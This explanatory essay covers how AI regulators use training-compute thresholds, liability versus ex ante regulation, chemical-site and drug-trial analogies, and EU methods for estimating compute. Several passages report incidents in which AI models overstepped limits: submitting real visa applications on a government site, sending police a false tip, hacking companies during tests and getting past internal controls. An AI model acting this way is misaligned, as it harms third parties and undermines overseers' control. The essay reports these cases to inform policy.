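# Why AI regulators use measures they can know before a model exists, and what this means for indicators of human control over institutions

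## What can be known about an AI model, and when

A general-purpose AI model is software that learns patterns from a very large body of data and can then do many kinds of work, such as writing text, producing computer code, analysing images and operating other programs. Lawmakers who want to place special duties on the most advanced models need a way to identify them. Several have chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and California's law on frontier AI sets it at 10²⁶. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, but nobody can test what a model does until it exists.

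Compute can be known before a model is trained, while capability can first be measured after training, which is usually still before release. Harm can occur at any stage from internal testing onward. The choice of rule therefore depends on whether regulators need a measure before training or before deployment, since one that is unavailable by the first deadline may be available well before the second.

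### What training compute counts

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a particular arrangement, called the architecture. During training, a computer runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters so that the model learns from the data. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations this process takes. Most of them are floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic on numbers that a computer stores as digits plus an exponent, so that 12.345 becomes 12345 × 10⁻³.

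FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the number of operations a chip can perform per second. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, the chip's rating is the car's speed. In Heim and Koessler's example, an Nvidia A100 chip performs 312 trillion operations per second, so one A100 running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 53,000 of these chips for a week, or 5,300 for ten weeks. Real training runs never keep every chip fully busy, so they need more chips or more time.

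Training has two main parts. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines the result, for instance by further training on selected examples (fine-tuning) or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones (reinforcement learning). Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually used around 1% as much compute. That advice is now dated, because improvements increasingly come from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues report in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives pre-training compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong, for much the same reason. Computing at the time of use is harder for a regulator to deal with than post-training,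 since no count of training compute includes it.

Training compute is an input metric. Like spending and staff numbers, it measures what goes into making a model. A capability measure concerns what the trained model can do, and obtaining it requires testing. Heim and Koessler explain that more compute tends to lower a model's loss, which is a measure of its errors, that lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and that greater capability tends to go with greater risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so they call compute a very crude proxy for risk. Capability is a closer proxy but still an imperfect one, because risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself.

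### From the plan to wide use

In the planning stage, the developer chooses the architecture and the amount of data, which is enough to estimate training compute. It has commercial reasons to estimate accurately, because computing for a 10²⁶ run costs roughly $70 million, according to Heim and Koessler, who call the rental prices behind that figure optimistic. At this stage, the developer can only forecast what the model will be able to do. Until recently, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), governments learned of a new cutting-edge model when the company announced it, unless the company chose to tell them sooner.

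During training, the developer can track how many operations have been used and how far the loss has fallen. A regulator has, at most, the compute figure the developer reports. Heim and Koessler point out that the firms renting out the chips could confirm that figure without seeing the model's design. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds no independent technical way to verify that reported compute is accurate or that developers have disclosed every relevant run.

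Testing overlaps with the later part of training, because developers typically alternate between refining a model and testing it until it meets their specification. These tests provide the first measures of the model's capabilities. Bengio and colleagues warn of an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the world.

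The company may then use the model internally before any customer sees it. Bengio and colleagues observe that outsiders know especially little about models at this stage. But California requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

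Release gives outsiders access to the model through an app, a programming interface or downloadable parameters. Under an executive order of June 2026, the US government asks developers for access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before the developers release them to other trusted partners. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* notes that this is formally voluntary, but a company that declines may face national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. No one can learn how many people use the model, or how heavily they rely on it, until it is widely adopted.

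The table shows the most each party can know. The regulator's column varies by jurisdiction, and the entries here come mostly from the United States. They include the New York duties that start on 1 January 2027, which The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes.

| Stage | Developer | Regulator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Architecture, data and budget; an estimate of training compute; a forecast of capability | The estimate, if a law requires notice or the developer volunteers it | Little beyond company announcements |
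| Training | Operations so far; loss; early test results | The developer's own figure for compute, without an independent technical check | Little beyond company announcements |
| Testing | Total training compute; capability results; incidents it detects | Whatever the developer shares; its own test results, if the developer grants early access | Almost nothing, unless an incident reaches outsiders |
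| Internal use | Performance and failures on real work | In California, periodic summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Very little |
| Release | First feedback from outside users | The developer's safety documents; the model itself | In California, a transparency report; direct experience of the model |
| Wide adoption | Number of users; patterns of use; misuse it detects | Reports of critical incidents: within 15 days in California, according to National Law Review, and within 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers | Documented harms; independent research; press reports |

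Real projects do not always fit neatly into six rows. Many current systems are AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions with little human supervision. An agent tested with an internet connection is already acting in the real world. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that agents blur the boundaries between development, testing and deployment, and that tests before deployment poorly predict how agents behave in operation.

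The developer's column is also optimistic about what developers know, since a developer knows only what it detects. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026, none of which the department processed. In another episode, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic did not detect this until late September, so for about two months it knew no more about the event than the public did. The police heard about it in early October.

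Other incidents did more damage. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* reports that Anthropic's Claude models hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and that OpenAI agents got past internal controls and compromised the infrastructure of the AI startup Hugging Face.

### Two deadlines

If an authority wants a developer to protect a model from theft during training, it has to rely on an input metric, since no results for the finished model exist yet. Heim and Koessler give this case as a reason to estimate compute in advance, because the developer can then have strong cybersecurity in place before training begins.

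If the authority instead wants to keep a model with dangerous biological knowledge away from the public, it can wait for test results. Compute may still help it decide which models to test, but it would be odd to base the final decision on compute when tests measure the danger more directly, even if imperfectly.

"Deployment" is too imprecise a name for the later deadline, because Bengio and colleagues apply the word to a developer's internal use as well as release to customers. A rule that takes effect only at public release comes too late to cover earlier internal use or testing, and the Claude models broke into three companies during testing.

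### Rules before harm and rules after it

An ex ante rule applies before harm occurs, and an ex post rule applies after it. Under liability, the standard ex post rule, the person who suffers damage sues and a court decides whether the developer must pay.

Ex ante rules differ in how much they demand. Under a notification regime, a developer must tell an authority about an activity but need not wait for permission. From October 2023 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025, for example, US Executive Order 14110 required companies to notify the government of ongoing or planned work on models above a compute threshold. Under a licensing regime, the developer may not begin until an authority permits it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes something similar, in which only developers who submit to oversight would be authorised to train potentially risky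 frontier systems. By contrast, Mondaq reports that the June 2026 order expressly authorises no mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for new models.

A licence to train has to be based on what an authority can know at the planning stage, while a licence to release can also use test results. Liability can be based on the harm itself, which is why Heim and Koessler say that tort and criminal law should not depend on compute thresholds. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a court might still treat a large amount of compute as a sign that the developer could have foreseen the harm. The two positions are compatible, because Heim and Koessler are discussing who falls under the law, while Pistillo and colleagues are discussing what counts as evidence in a case.

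A duty to report incidents is harder to classify, because it starts after something has gone wrong but possibly before anyone has been harmed. US policy on this was unsettled in late 2026. In September, CNA found that a company which discovered alarming behaviour in testing might have no clear obligation to disclose it unless there was a data breach, an effect on investors or some other specific trigger. In October, the White House's task force on advanced AI called disclosure a national security obligation, but Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, reports that its statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, still described federal policy as largely favouring voluntary safeguards, and the bills that would make incident reporting and pre-deployment evaluations mandatory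 had not become law.

### Leading and lagging indicators

A leading indicator changes before an event of concern, early enough to act on, while a lagging indicator changes only after the event. The same measure can be either, depending on the event. For example, a model's score on a test of hacking ability is a leading indicator of its first attack on an outside company, provided the test comes first. But the score is a lagging indicator of the model acquiring that ability, because the model already had it when tested, and a thief could already have stolen the model.

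Incident reports are another example. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* summarises voluntary practices that the three US agencies issued in October 2026 for incidents in which agents undermine their operators' controls during training and evaluation. According to Hoefer, the guidance also covers near-misses, which stopped short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If a weak control allowed the near-miss, a report of it is a lagging indicator of that weakness and a leading indicator of the harm the weakness might cause next time.

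Whether an indicator is available early enough to act on depends on how quickly an authority can respond, as well as on when the indicator can be known. A test result that arrives a week before release is useful to an authority that can respond in a day, but too late for one that needs three months.

This vocabulary also applies to human control over an institution, which is people's practical ability to use the institution's procedures to set its aims, challenge its decisions and change its course. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people keep economies, cultures and states roughly in line with their interests in two ways: explicitly, through acts such as voting and consumer choice, and implicitly, because these systems need human labour and thought to function. If AI takes over that labour and thought, they argue, people could lose their influence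 in small steps, with no sudden takeover, until the loss is effectively irreversible. The economy might meanwhile look healthy by the usual figures, which is a good reason to measure human influence separately. Kulveit and colleagues call for attempts to estimate the degree of disempowerment. For any such measure, the event to name is the point after which people can no longer reverse the change, because an indicator that moves only after that point would come too late for anyone to use.

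## Deciding whether a rule has to act before harm occurs

An authority needs an early measure only if it has a reason to act before harm occurs. Acting early is expensive, because the authority has to check every company that might do harm, including the great majority that never would. If it waits, it has to check only the few that did, but the harm has already happened. Economists of law have studied this choice since the 1970s, mostly for factories, drugs and car accidents, and most of their reasoning applies to AI.

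### Checking inputs or checking outcomes

Donald Wittman's 1977 article *Prior Regulation versus Post Liability* describes an early version of the problem as a choice between monitoring inputs and monitoring outputs. Police enforcing a speed limit monitor an input, since they can stop a fast driver whether or not anyone gets hurt, while a claim for damages responds to an output, the collision. The choice depends on how much each costs to observe and how closely the input tracks the harm.

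Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, uses a numerical example to illustrate the cost of checking whether people take precautions. Under a negligence rule, people who cause harm pay for it only if they took less care than the law requires. In the example, a sprinkler system costs a restaurant $2,000 and cuts the risk of a fire from 4% to 1%. A fire does $100,000 of harm, so sprinklers prevent $3,000 of expected harm and are worth installing. Checking that a restaurant has them costs $500.

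Inspecting every restaurant for sprinklers costs $500 per restaurant. Under a negligence rule, a court makes the same $500 check only after a fire. The threat of a lawsuit is enough to make restaurants install sprinklers, and only 1% of them then have a fire, so the court's checks cost an average of $5 per restaurant. Inspecting every restaurant is worthwhile only if a check costs less than $1,000, while the negligence rule is worthwhile up to $100,000 per check. Random inspections reduce this gap but don't eliminate it, because inspectors must keep visiting restaurants that already comply.

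Liability should be the default if enforcement costs are the only consideration. Shavell adds that regulation may still be better when injurers could not pay for the harm or when victims would struggle to prove who caused it.

### When the threat of a lawsuit is too weak

Those exceptions come from Shavell's earlier work. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983; published as a journal article in 1984) identifies four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay in full, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and administrative cost. The companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), includes the first three in a mathematical model.

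In the model, a company spends an amount x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If an accident would cause harm h, the best level of care for society is the one that minimises

x + p(x) × h.

A company under strict liability instead minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

where q is the chance that someone sues after an accident and y is the value of the company's assets. The two expressions match only if a lawsuit is certain and the company can pay for all the harm. Suppose a company with $1 billion in assets could cause $10 billion of harm and has an even chance of escaping suit. It expects to pay $500 million after an accident, so it takes care as though the harm were a twentieth of its true size.

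A regulatory standard avoids this problem because the company must meet it regardless of what a court might later make it pay. But the regulator in the model cannot see how much harm each company could do, so it sets a single standard suited to the average. Low-risk companies then spend too much on care and high-risk companies too little. Regulation does better than liability when q or y is low enough, or when companies are similar enough for one standard to suit them all.

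A shortage of assets matters less under a negligence rule, because a careful company owes nothing. In the sprinkler example, any restaurant with more than $50,000 in assets would still install the system, even though a fire does $100,000 of harm. The incentive to take care fails only when a company's assets are far less than the damage it could do.

### Do these conditions hold for advanced AI?

Developers know far more about their models than any authority does, which is a good reason to rely on liability for ordinary harms. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports that economic analyses tend to find developers to be the "least-cost avoiders", the parties that can prevent harm most cheaply. But Shavell also extends his model to a regulator that knows something about the risk that companies do not. This could apply to a government with secret intelligence about attempts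 to build biological weapons.

The conclusion is less clear when neither side knows. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated ex ante schemes cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only in real use, and that scholars should therefore pay more attention to what happens after harm. This objection is strong against detailed safety standards written in advance, but weaker against duties to notify or to run tests. Those duties can produce some of the missing knowledge, although testers still have to decide what to look for.

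Whether an injurer can pay for a harm depends on how large the harm is. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses injurers, including firms, that cannot pay what a court orders. A large AI developer can compensate a customer for faulty code, but probably no developer could pay for a pandemic. Insurance might cover part of the shortfall, and *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* uses nuclear power as a precedent. However, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out, the scope of liability limits what insurers can regulate. Insurers also need to observe a developer's precautions and charge careless developers more. Otherwise, a policy that pays for accidents gives the developer less reason to avoid them.

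Whether developers could escape a lawsuit is more disputed. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues that fault is hard to trace and assign, because AI systems are complex and many parties may contribute to a harmful output. It also expects lawsuits to take years and end in fines too small to matter, so it proposes making executives personally liable. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) adds that some AI harms, like some harms to health, may be latent. People cannot sue over an injury they have not noticed, or one that nobody has traced to an AI model, as with the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

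Legislators can make suing easier, though. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* describes reforms and proposals that would presume an AI system to be defective unless the developer shows otherwise. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) criticised the EU's AI Act while it was still under negotiation and proposed relying mainly on liability instead, divided between developers and the businesses that deploy their models. In Shavell's terms, such reforms raise q, the chance that a developer is sued, but leave y, the assets it can pay from, unchanged. They would therefore help the victims of a biased hiring tool much more than the victims of a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer.

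Administrative cost is a weaker reason to rely on liability for AI than for restaurants. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, and checking each one costs little compared with the harm at stake. A compute threshold can keep the number of companies small. It also selects developers of similar scale, which may reduce the waste from holding them all to one standard. But a threshold low enough to cover thousands of models would make administrative cost a problem again, as it is when inspecting every restaurant.

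*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sensibly treats tort law, the body of law behind most claims for damages, as reasonably well suited to many harms from the use of AI but weak as a way to govern the development of frontier models. The case for acting before harm occurs rests mainly on harms that are too large to pay for or too hard to trace.

### Using both kinds of rule

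Many industries face both kinds of rule at once. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, offer a justification that does not depend on bankruptcy or on injurers escaping suit. They assume that a company does not know exactly how much care a court will demand. The company minimises

C(x) + A(x) × R(x),

where C(x) is the cost of care, A(x) is the expected cost of accidents, and R(x) is the chance that a court will judge the company's care insufficient.

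Extra care therefore reduces accidents and also makes a court less likely to find the company negligent. If the court's standard is fairly predictable, a little extra care greatly improves the company's chance of winning, so the company may take more care than is worthwhile for society. The company takes too little care if the standard is very unpredictable, because a little more would hardly change its chance of winning.

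Their example of great uncertainty was genetic engineering, then a new technology whose accidents nobody could assess. Frontier AI is similar. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes that proposals such as SB 1047, a California bill the governor vetoed in 2024, would leave judges and juries to decide how much care a developer owes when customers misuse its model.

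A regulatory minimum reduces a company's uncertainty about how much care a court will require, because the company knows that no court will accept less than the minimum. This raises the level of care. The best minimum is lower than the level of care society wants, since fear of liability leads companies to do more than the minimum. If companies are already too cautious, however, the minimum makes things worse. In the published article, Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) again concluded that regulation can correct these inefficiencies, although Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on it, found that the argument needed a mild additional assumption.

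Shavell's model also implies that the regulator should set a lower standard when liability will push some companies to go beyond it. If liability is too weak to do that, the standard should be as high as it would be if nobody could sue. Kolstad and colleagues say much the same about cases where a successful lawsuit is impossible, and suggest that these might include a new harm whose consequences are unclear but may be catastrophic. A light early rule backed by liability is therefore a reasonable way to handle everyday AI harms, but preventing catastrophic ones has to depend almost entirely on the early rule.

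### Chemical sites and medicines

A rule that acts before harm occurs still needs evidence to act on, and two established regimes use very different kinds. The EU's Seveso III Directive, named after an Italian town contaminated by dioxin from a chemical plant in 1976, applies to sites that hold dangerous substances above certain quantities. The threshold is 10 tonnes for chlorine and 2,500 tonnes for petrol and similar fuels. These thresholds apply to the largest amount likely to be on the site at any one time, which an operator can work out from its plans.

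The directive can apply to a site that holds less than the threshold amount of each substance, because the fractions are added together. If a site has 6 tonnes of chlorine, it has 0.6 of the 10-tonne threshold for chlorine. If it also has 25 tonnes of anhydrous ammonia, it has 0.5 of the 50-tonne threshold for ammonia. The total is 1.1, which is more than 1, so the directive applies.

The operator must notify the authority a reasonable time before construction or operation starts. Above a second threshold (25 tonnes for chlorine), it must also submit a safety report. The authority gives its conclusions on the report before the site opens, and must prohibit it from opening if its precautions are seriously deficient. The rules are therefore a notification regime below the second threshold and come close to licensing above it.

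Quantity works as a trigger in the Seveso directive partly because releasing chlorine over a town to measure the harm would be unacceptable. Another reason is that chemists know how poisonous chlorine is, and the directive can give each substance its own threshold. Nothing similar exists for training compute. Two models trained with the same number of operations can differ greatly in what they can do, but a compute law usually counts every operation alike. Seveso is a good precedent for requiring notice based on an input, but a weaker one for treating that input as a measure of danger.

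Medicines regulators rely on outcomes instead. In the United States, a company must show through clinical trials that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. These trials typically start with 20 to 100 people and later involve up to about 3,000. Once the drug is on sale, the manufacturer also faces strict liability for harm, as Kolstad and colleagues note.

Wittman's distinction between inputs and outputs is separate from the question of timing, because a drug trial measures outputs in a small group before the drug reaches everyone else. A licensing regime can use either, as long as the authority can know it by its deadline, and trials can supply outputs in time if researchers can run them safely. Before the first human trial, when there are no results in people yet, US regulators look at animal studies and the planned dose. They have 30 days to stop the trial from starting.

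Trials can also miss rare side effects. If a side effect affects one user in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 74% chance of producing no cases. This is one reason to keep monitoring and liability in place after a licence is granted.

For AI, a test in a closed environment serves the same purpose as a clinical trial, although such tests predict real behaviour imperfectly. Volunteers in a drug trial agree to take the drug, but the three companies that Claude models broke into during cybersecurity tests had not agreed to any risk. If an authority cannot be confident that a test will stay contained, it needs a rule that applies before the test.

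### An invented example

When safe tests are available, an authority still has to decide how many models to test. In an invented example, developers plan 1,000 models, 5 of which are dangerous. Each dangerous model would cause $500 million of harm if nobody responded. Once the harm reveals the danger, people can avert 40% of that total, leaving $300 million per model. A test costs $2 million and is always accurate, and developers can fix or withhold a dangerous model at no further cost. A filter based on compute flags 30 models, including 4 of the 5 dangerous ones.

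If the authority waits, the expected cost is 5 × $300 million, or $1.5 billion. Testing every model prevents all the harm but costs 1,000 × $2 million, or $2 billion. Testing only the flagged models costs $60 million and misses one dangerous model, which does $300 million of harm, for a total of $360 million. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute as a first filter of this kind.

Testing everything is worse than waiting here, for the same reason that inspecting every restaurant can be wasteful, but the filter makes early action affordable. To see how far this depends on the 40% figure, let r be the share of harm that nobody can avert once it begins. Waiting costs $2,500 million × r, while filtering and testing costs $60 million + $500 million × r. The two are equal when r is 3%, so waiting costs less only if people can avert more than about 97% of the harm.

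The filter does not have to be very accurate either. Testing a group of models is cheaper than waiting if

dangerous models in the group ÷ all models in the group > cost of a test ÷ harm that testing prevents.

With these figures, the right-hand side is $2 million ÷ $300 million, so testing breaks even when 1 in 150 of the tested models is dangerous. Among all 1,000 models, 1 in 200 is dangerous, which is slightly too few to justify testing them all. Among the flagged models, 4 in 30 are dangerous, well above the break-even point. A filter only a third better than picking models at random would reach that point.

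The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Filter, then test | Wait | Test every model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $360m | $1.5bn | $2bn |
| The filter flags 300 models, including 4 dangerous ones | $900m | $1.5bn | $2bn |
| The filter flags 30 models, including 1 dangerous one | $1.26bn | $1.5bn | $2bn |
| The filter flags 30 models, none of them dangerous | $1.56bn | $1.5bn | $2bn |
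| Tests miss half of the dangerous models | $960m | $1.5bn | $2.75bn |
| Tests wrongly block 10% of safe models, at a cost of $100m each | $620m | $1.5bn | $11.95bn |
| Nobody can avert any harm afterwards | $560m | $2.5bn | $2bn |
| The dangerous model that the filter misses would cause $5bn of harm | $3.06bn | $4.2bn | $2bn |

Filtering and testing remains better than waiting despite large errors of most kinds. With 4 dangerous models in the flagged group, the filter could flag as many as 600 models before waiting became equally good. A test that caught only 1 dangerous model in 20 would make filtering and testing no better than waiting. The filter fails if it catches no dangerous models, which could happen if danger no longer depended much on compute or if developers learned to stay under the threshold.

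False alarms could also reverse the result. If tests wrongly block 10% of safe models, waiting becomes cheaper once each wrongly blocked model costs more than about $440 million, which is realistic for models that would bring large benefits. But false alarms weaken the case for testing every model even more, because nearly all of the 1,000 models are safe.

### Harm that nobody can undo

The share of harm that people can avert afterwards depends partly on how a developer releases its model. To limit the harm, someone has to notice it, trace it to the model and stop the model. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall parameters that thousands of people have downloaded. For the same model, the share could therefore be close to 40% if the developer hosts it and close to zero if people can download it. At zero, waiting costs $2.5 billion, more than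 testing all 1,000 models.

Irreversible harm strengthens the case for acting early, but not necessarily the case for using compute to decide which models to test. In the last row of the table, the filter misses the most destructive model, and testing every model becomes the cheapest policy. An authority would have this problem if it feared a small, specialised model trained on biological data. It would need a second filter, perhaps based on the training data, or it would have to pay to test many more models.

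How early a rule must act depends on when the irreversible step occurs. If that step is publishing a model's parameters online, a test before release is early enough, but protecting against theft during training requires a rule that acts sooner.

Acting early can also cause losses. If an authority holds back a safe model for three months, people who would have used it lose three months of benefits, even if the authority approves it later. Still, a delay is usually easier to correct than the release of a dangerous model. This supports a pause long enough to run a useful test, but not an indefinite ban on every model above a threshold.

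To sue, people must also be able to identify who injured them and use a court. In the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, there may be no single injurer and no particular loss to claim. People may also no longer control the courts. Liability could do very little in those circumstances.

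## Estimating training compute before training starts

A compute filter works only if developers can calculate a model's training compute before training starts and all count the same things. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains how to estimate training compute for the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

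### Two ways to calculate it

A developer can count either the work its chips will do or the work its model requires. The Commission accepts both approaches, and any other method that is accurate enough. The hardware formula is

C = N × L × H × U,

where:

- C is training compute, in FLOP;
- N is the number of chips;
- L is how long they run, in seconds;
- H is the peak performance of one chip, in FLOP per second;
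- U is utilisation, the average share of peak performance that the chips achieve.

Suppose a developer plans to run 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip has a peak performance of 989 teraFLOP (989 × 10¹² FLOP) per second, and the developer expects 40% utilisation. Then

C = 50,000 × 7,776,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

If the number of chips will change during the run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results.

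The architecture formula is an approximation for large dense transformers. A transformer is the type of network behind most language models, and a dense one uses all its parameters on every piece of data. The formula is

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, which are short pieces of text such as words or parts of words. A token counts again each time the model trains on it. One model in the Commission's examples went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D was about 10 trillion.

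The factor of 6 comes from the two steps of training (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*). The model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. The computer then works backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust the parameters, which takes about four more.

If the developer's plan is for a model with 500 billion parameters and 50 trillion training tokens, then

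C ≈ 6 × (500 × 10⁹) × (50 × 10¹²) = 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The two estimates agree in this example because it assumes that training goes exactly as planned. Erben and colleagues compared the two estimates for 23 real models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average.

The architecture formula leaves out some of the computation needed to process long texts, but this usually makes little difference. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a more detailed calculation.

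Utilisation is harder to predict. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or the results of earlier calculations, and Erben and colleagues report that utilisation in language-model training is typically between 20% and 60%. In the worked example, 20% would give 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 60% would give 2.3 × 10²⁶. A developer that has already tested its software on the same chips can narrow this range considerably, but an outsider usually can't.

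Peak performance also depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. Chips typically perform twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, and the 989 teraFLOP figure is for 16-bit numbers. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. A developer that trains with 8-bit numbers but uses the 16-bit figure for H will therefore report about half the true total.

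### What to include

Either formula can give a precise answer to the wrong question if the developer leaves out part of the work. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. It gives these examples:

| Count | No need to count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) |
| Fine-tuning and any other training that changes the model's parameters | Exploratory research, and failed experiments whose results the developer discards |
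| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is public |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer merges or builds on | Training the parent model used in distillation |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning |

Synthetic data is data that an AI model has produced. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the best 10.

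Discarded samples can add a lot to the total compute. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If a model generates 100 samples of equal length and is then trained on 10 of them, generation takes 200 units of compute and training takes 60. A developer that counted only the training would report less than a quarter of the total.

In distillation, a model learns from the outputs of another model, the parent, which is usually larger. Suppose a developer uses 10²⁶ FLOP to train a parent and then 5 × 10²⁴ to train a smaller model from it. The smaller model stays below the EU threshold unless generating the parent's outputs adds too much compute, even though it would probably be much less capable without the parent. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* would also count the compute used to train the parent.

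The practical reason Erben and colleagues give for leaving them out is that nobody can reliably work out how much of one model's training compute benefits another. The difficulty is real, but the exclusion still gives developers an easy way to keep a capable model's compute count low.

Sources also disagree about whether to count compute used for safety work. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends excluding work that developers do only to reduce risks to society, so that the rules do not discourage it. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training, because it is often hard to separate from training that makes a model more capable. The Commission's list avoids most of this problem by counting all training that changes the model's parameters and excluding tests, which leave the model unchanged.

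### The 30% margin

The Commission asks developers for an estimate of training compute that is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. It allows this margin because developers may struggle to be precise, especially before training is complete. Developers must also document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

In the worked example, the estimate ranges from about 1.05 × 10²⁶ to 1.95 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The whole range is above the EU threshold, so the uncertainty doesn't affect whether the model exceeds it.

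Now suppose another developer plans a run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If that estimate could be off by 30 per cent in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.04 × 10²⁵. The estimate is below the EU threshold, but the top of the range is above it. The developer does not have to notify the Commission on the basis of this estimate alone, but it should closely monitor its actual and expected compute in case the total reaches the threshold. Any estimate between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ has a range that includes the threshold.

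In this range, the choice of formula can also determine whether an estimate exceeds the threshold. If the hardware formula gives 1.2 × 10²⁵ and the architecture formula gives 8.6 × 10²⁴, both could be within 30% of the true figure, but only the first is above the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend requiring both estimates and using their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which in this example is about 1.02 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold. This rule would give developers less room to choose a convenient estimate, but it would require more paperwork.

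### Why developers have the number early

A company has to buy or reserve the chips for a large training run in advance, so whoever approves the budget needs to know how many chips the run will use (N in the hardware formula) and for how long (L). The manufacturer publishes H, so the company only has to forecast U.

Erben and colleagues describe how the estimate typically improves as training approaches:

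| Time before training | What the developer knows | Quality of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3–12 months | Approximate model size and the most compute available | Very uncertain |
| 1–3 months | Architecture, approximate number of parameters and amount of data | Still substantially uncertain |
| 2–6 weeks | Results of small-scale experiments | More reliable |
| Up to 2 weeks | Final settings and committed chips | High confidence |

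These timings are inferred partly from limited public information, and companies' schedules vary. But the order makes sense, because developers have good reason to test a plan cheaply before paying for the full run. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said in a podcast quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that developers want to be sure they have the right algorithm before they spend heavily on compute.

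The Commission expects developers to estimate training compute before the large pre-training run begins. An estimate made in the last two weeks before the run is fairly reliable but leaves an authority little time to act. An authority that needed several months to prepare would have to use a much rougher estimate.

### When the plan changes

An accurate estimate for the planned training run can be wrong for the finished model if the developer changes the plan. Suppose the developer of the 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP run sees that the model is still improving near the end and decides to train it on 30% more data. The total rises to 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU threshold. Any extension of more than 25% would also put the model above the threshold.

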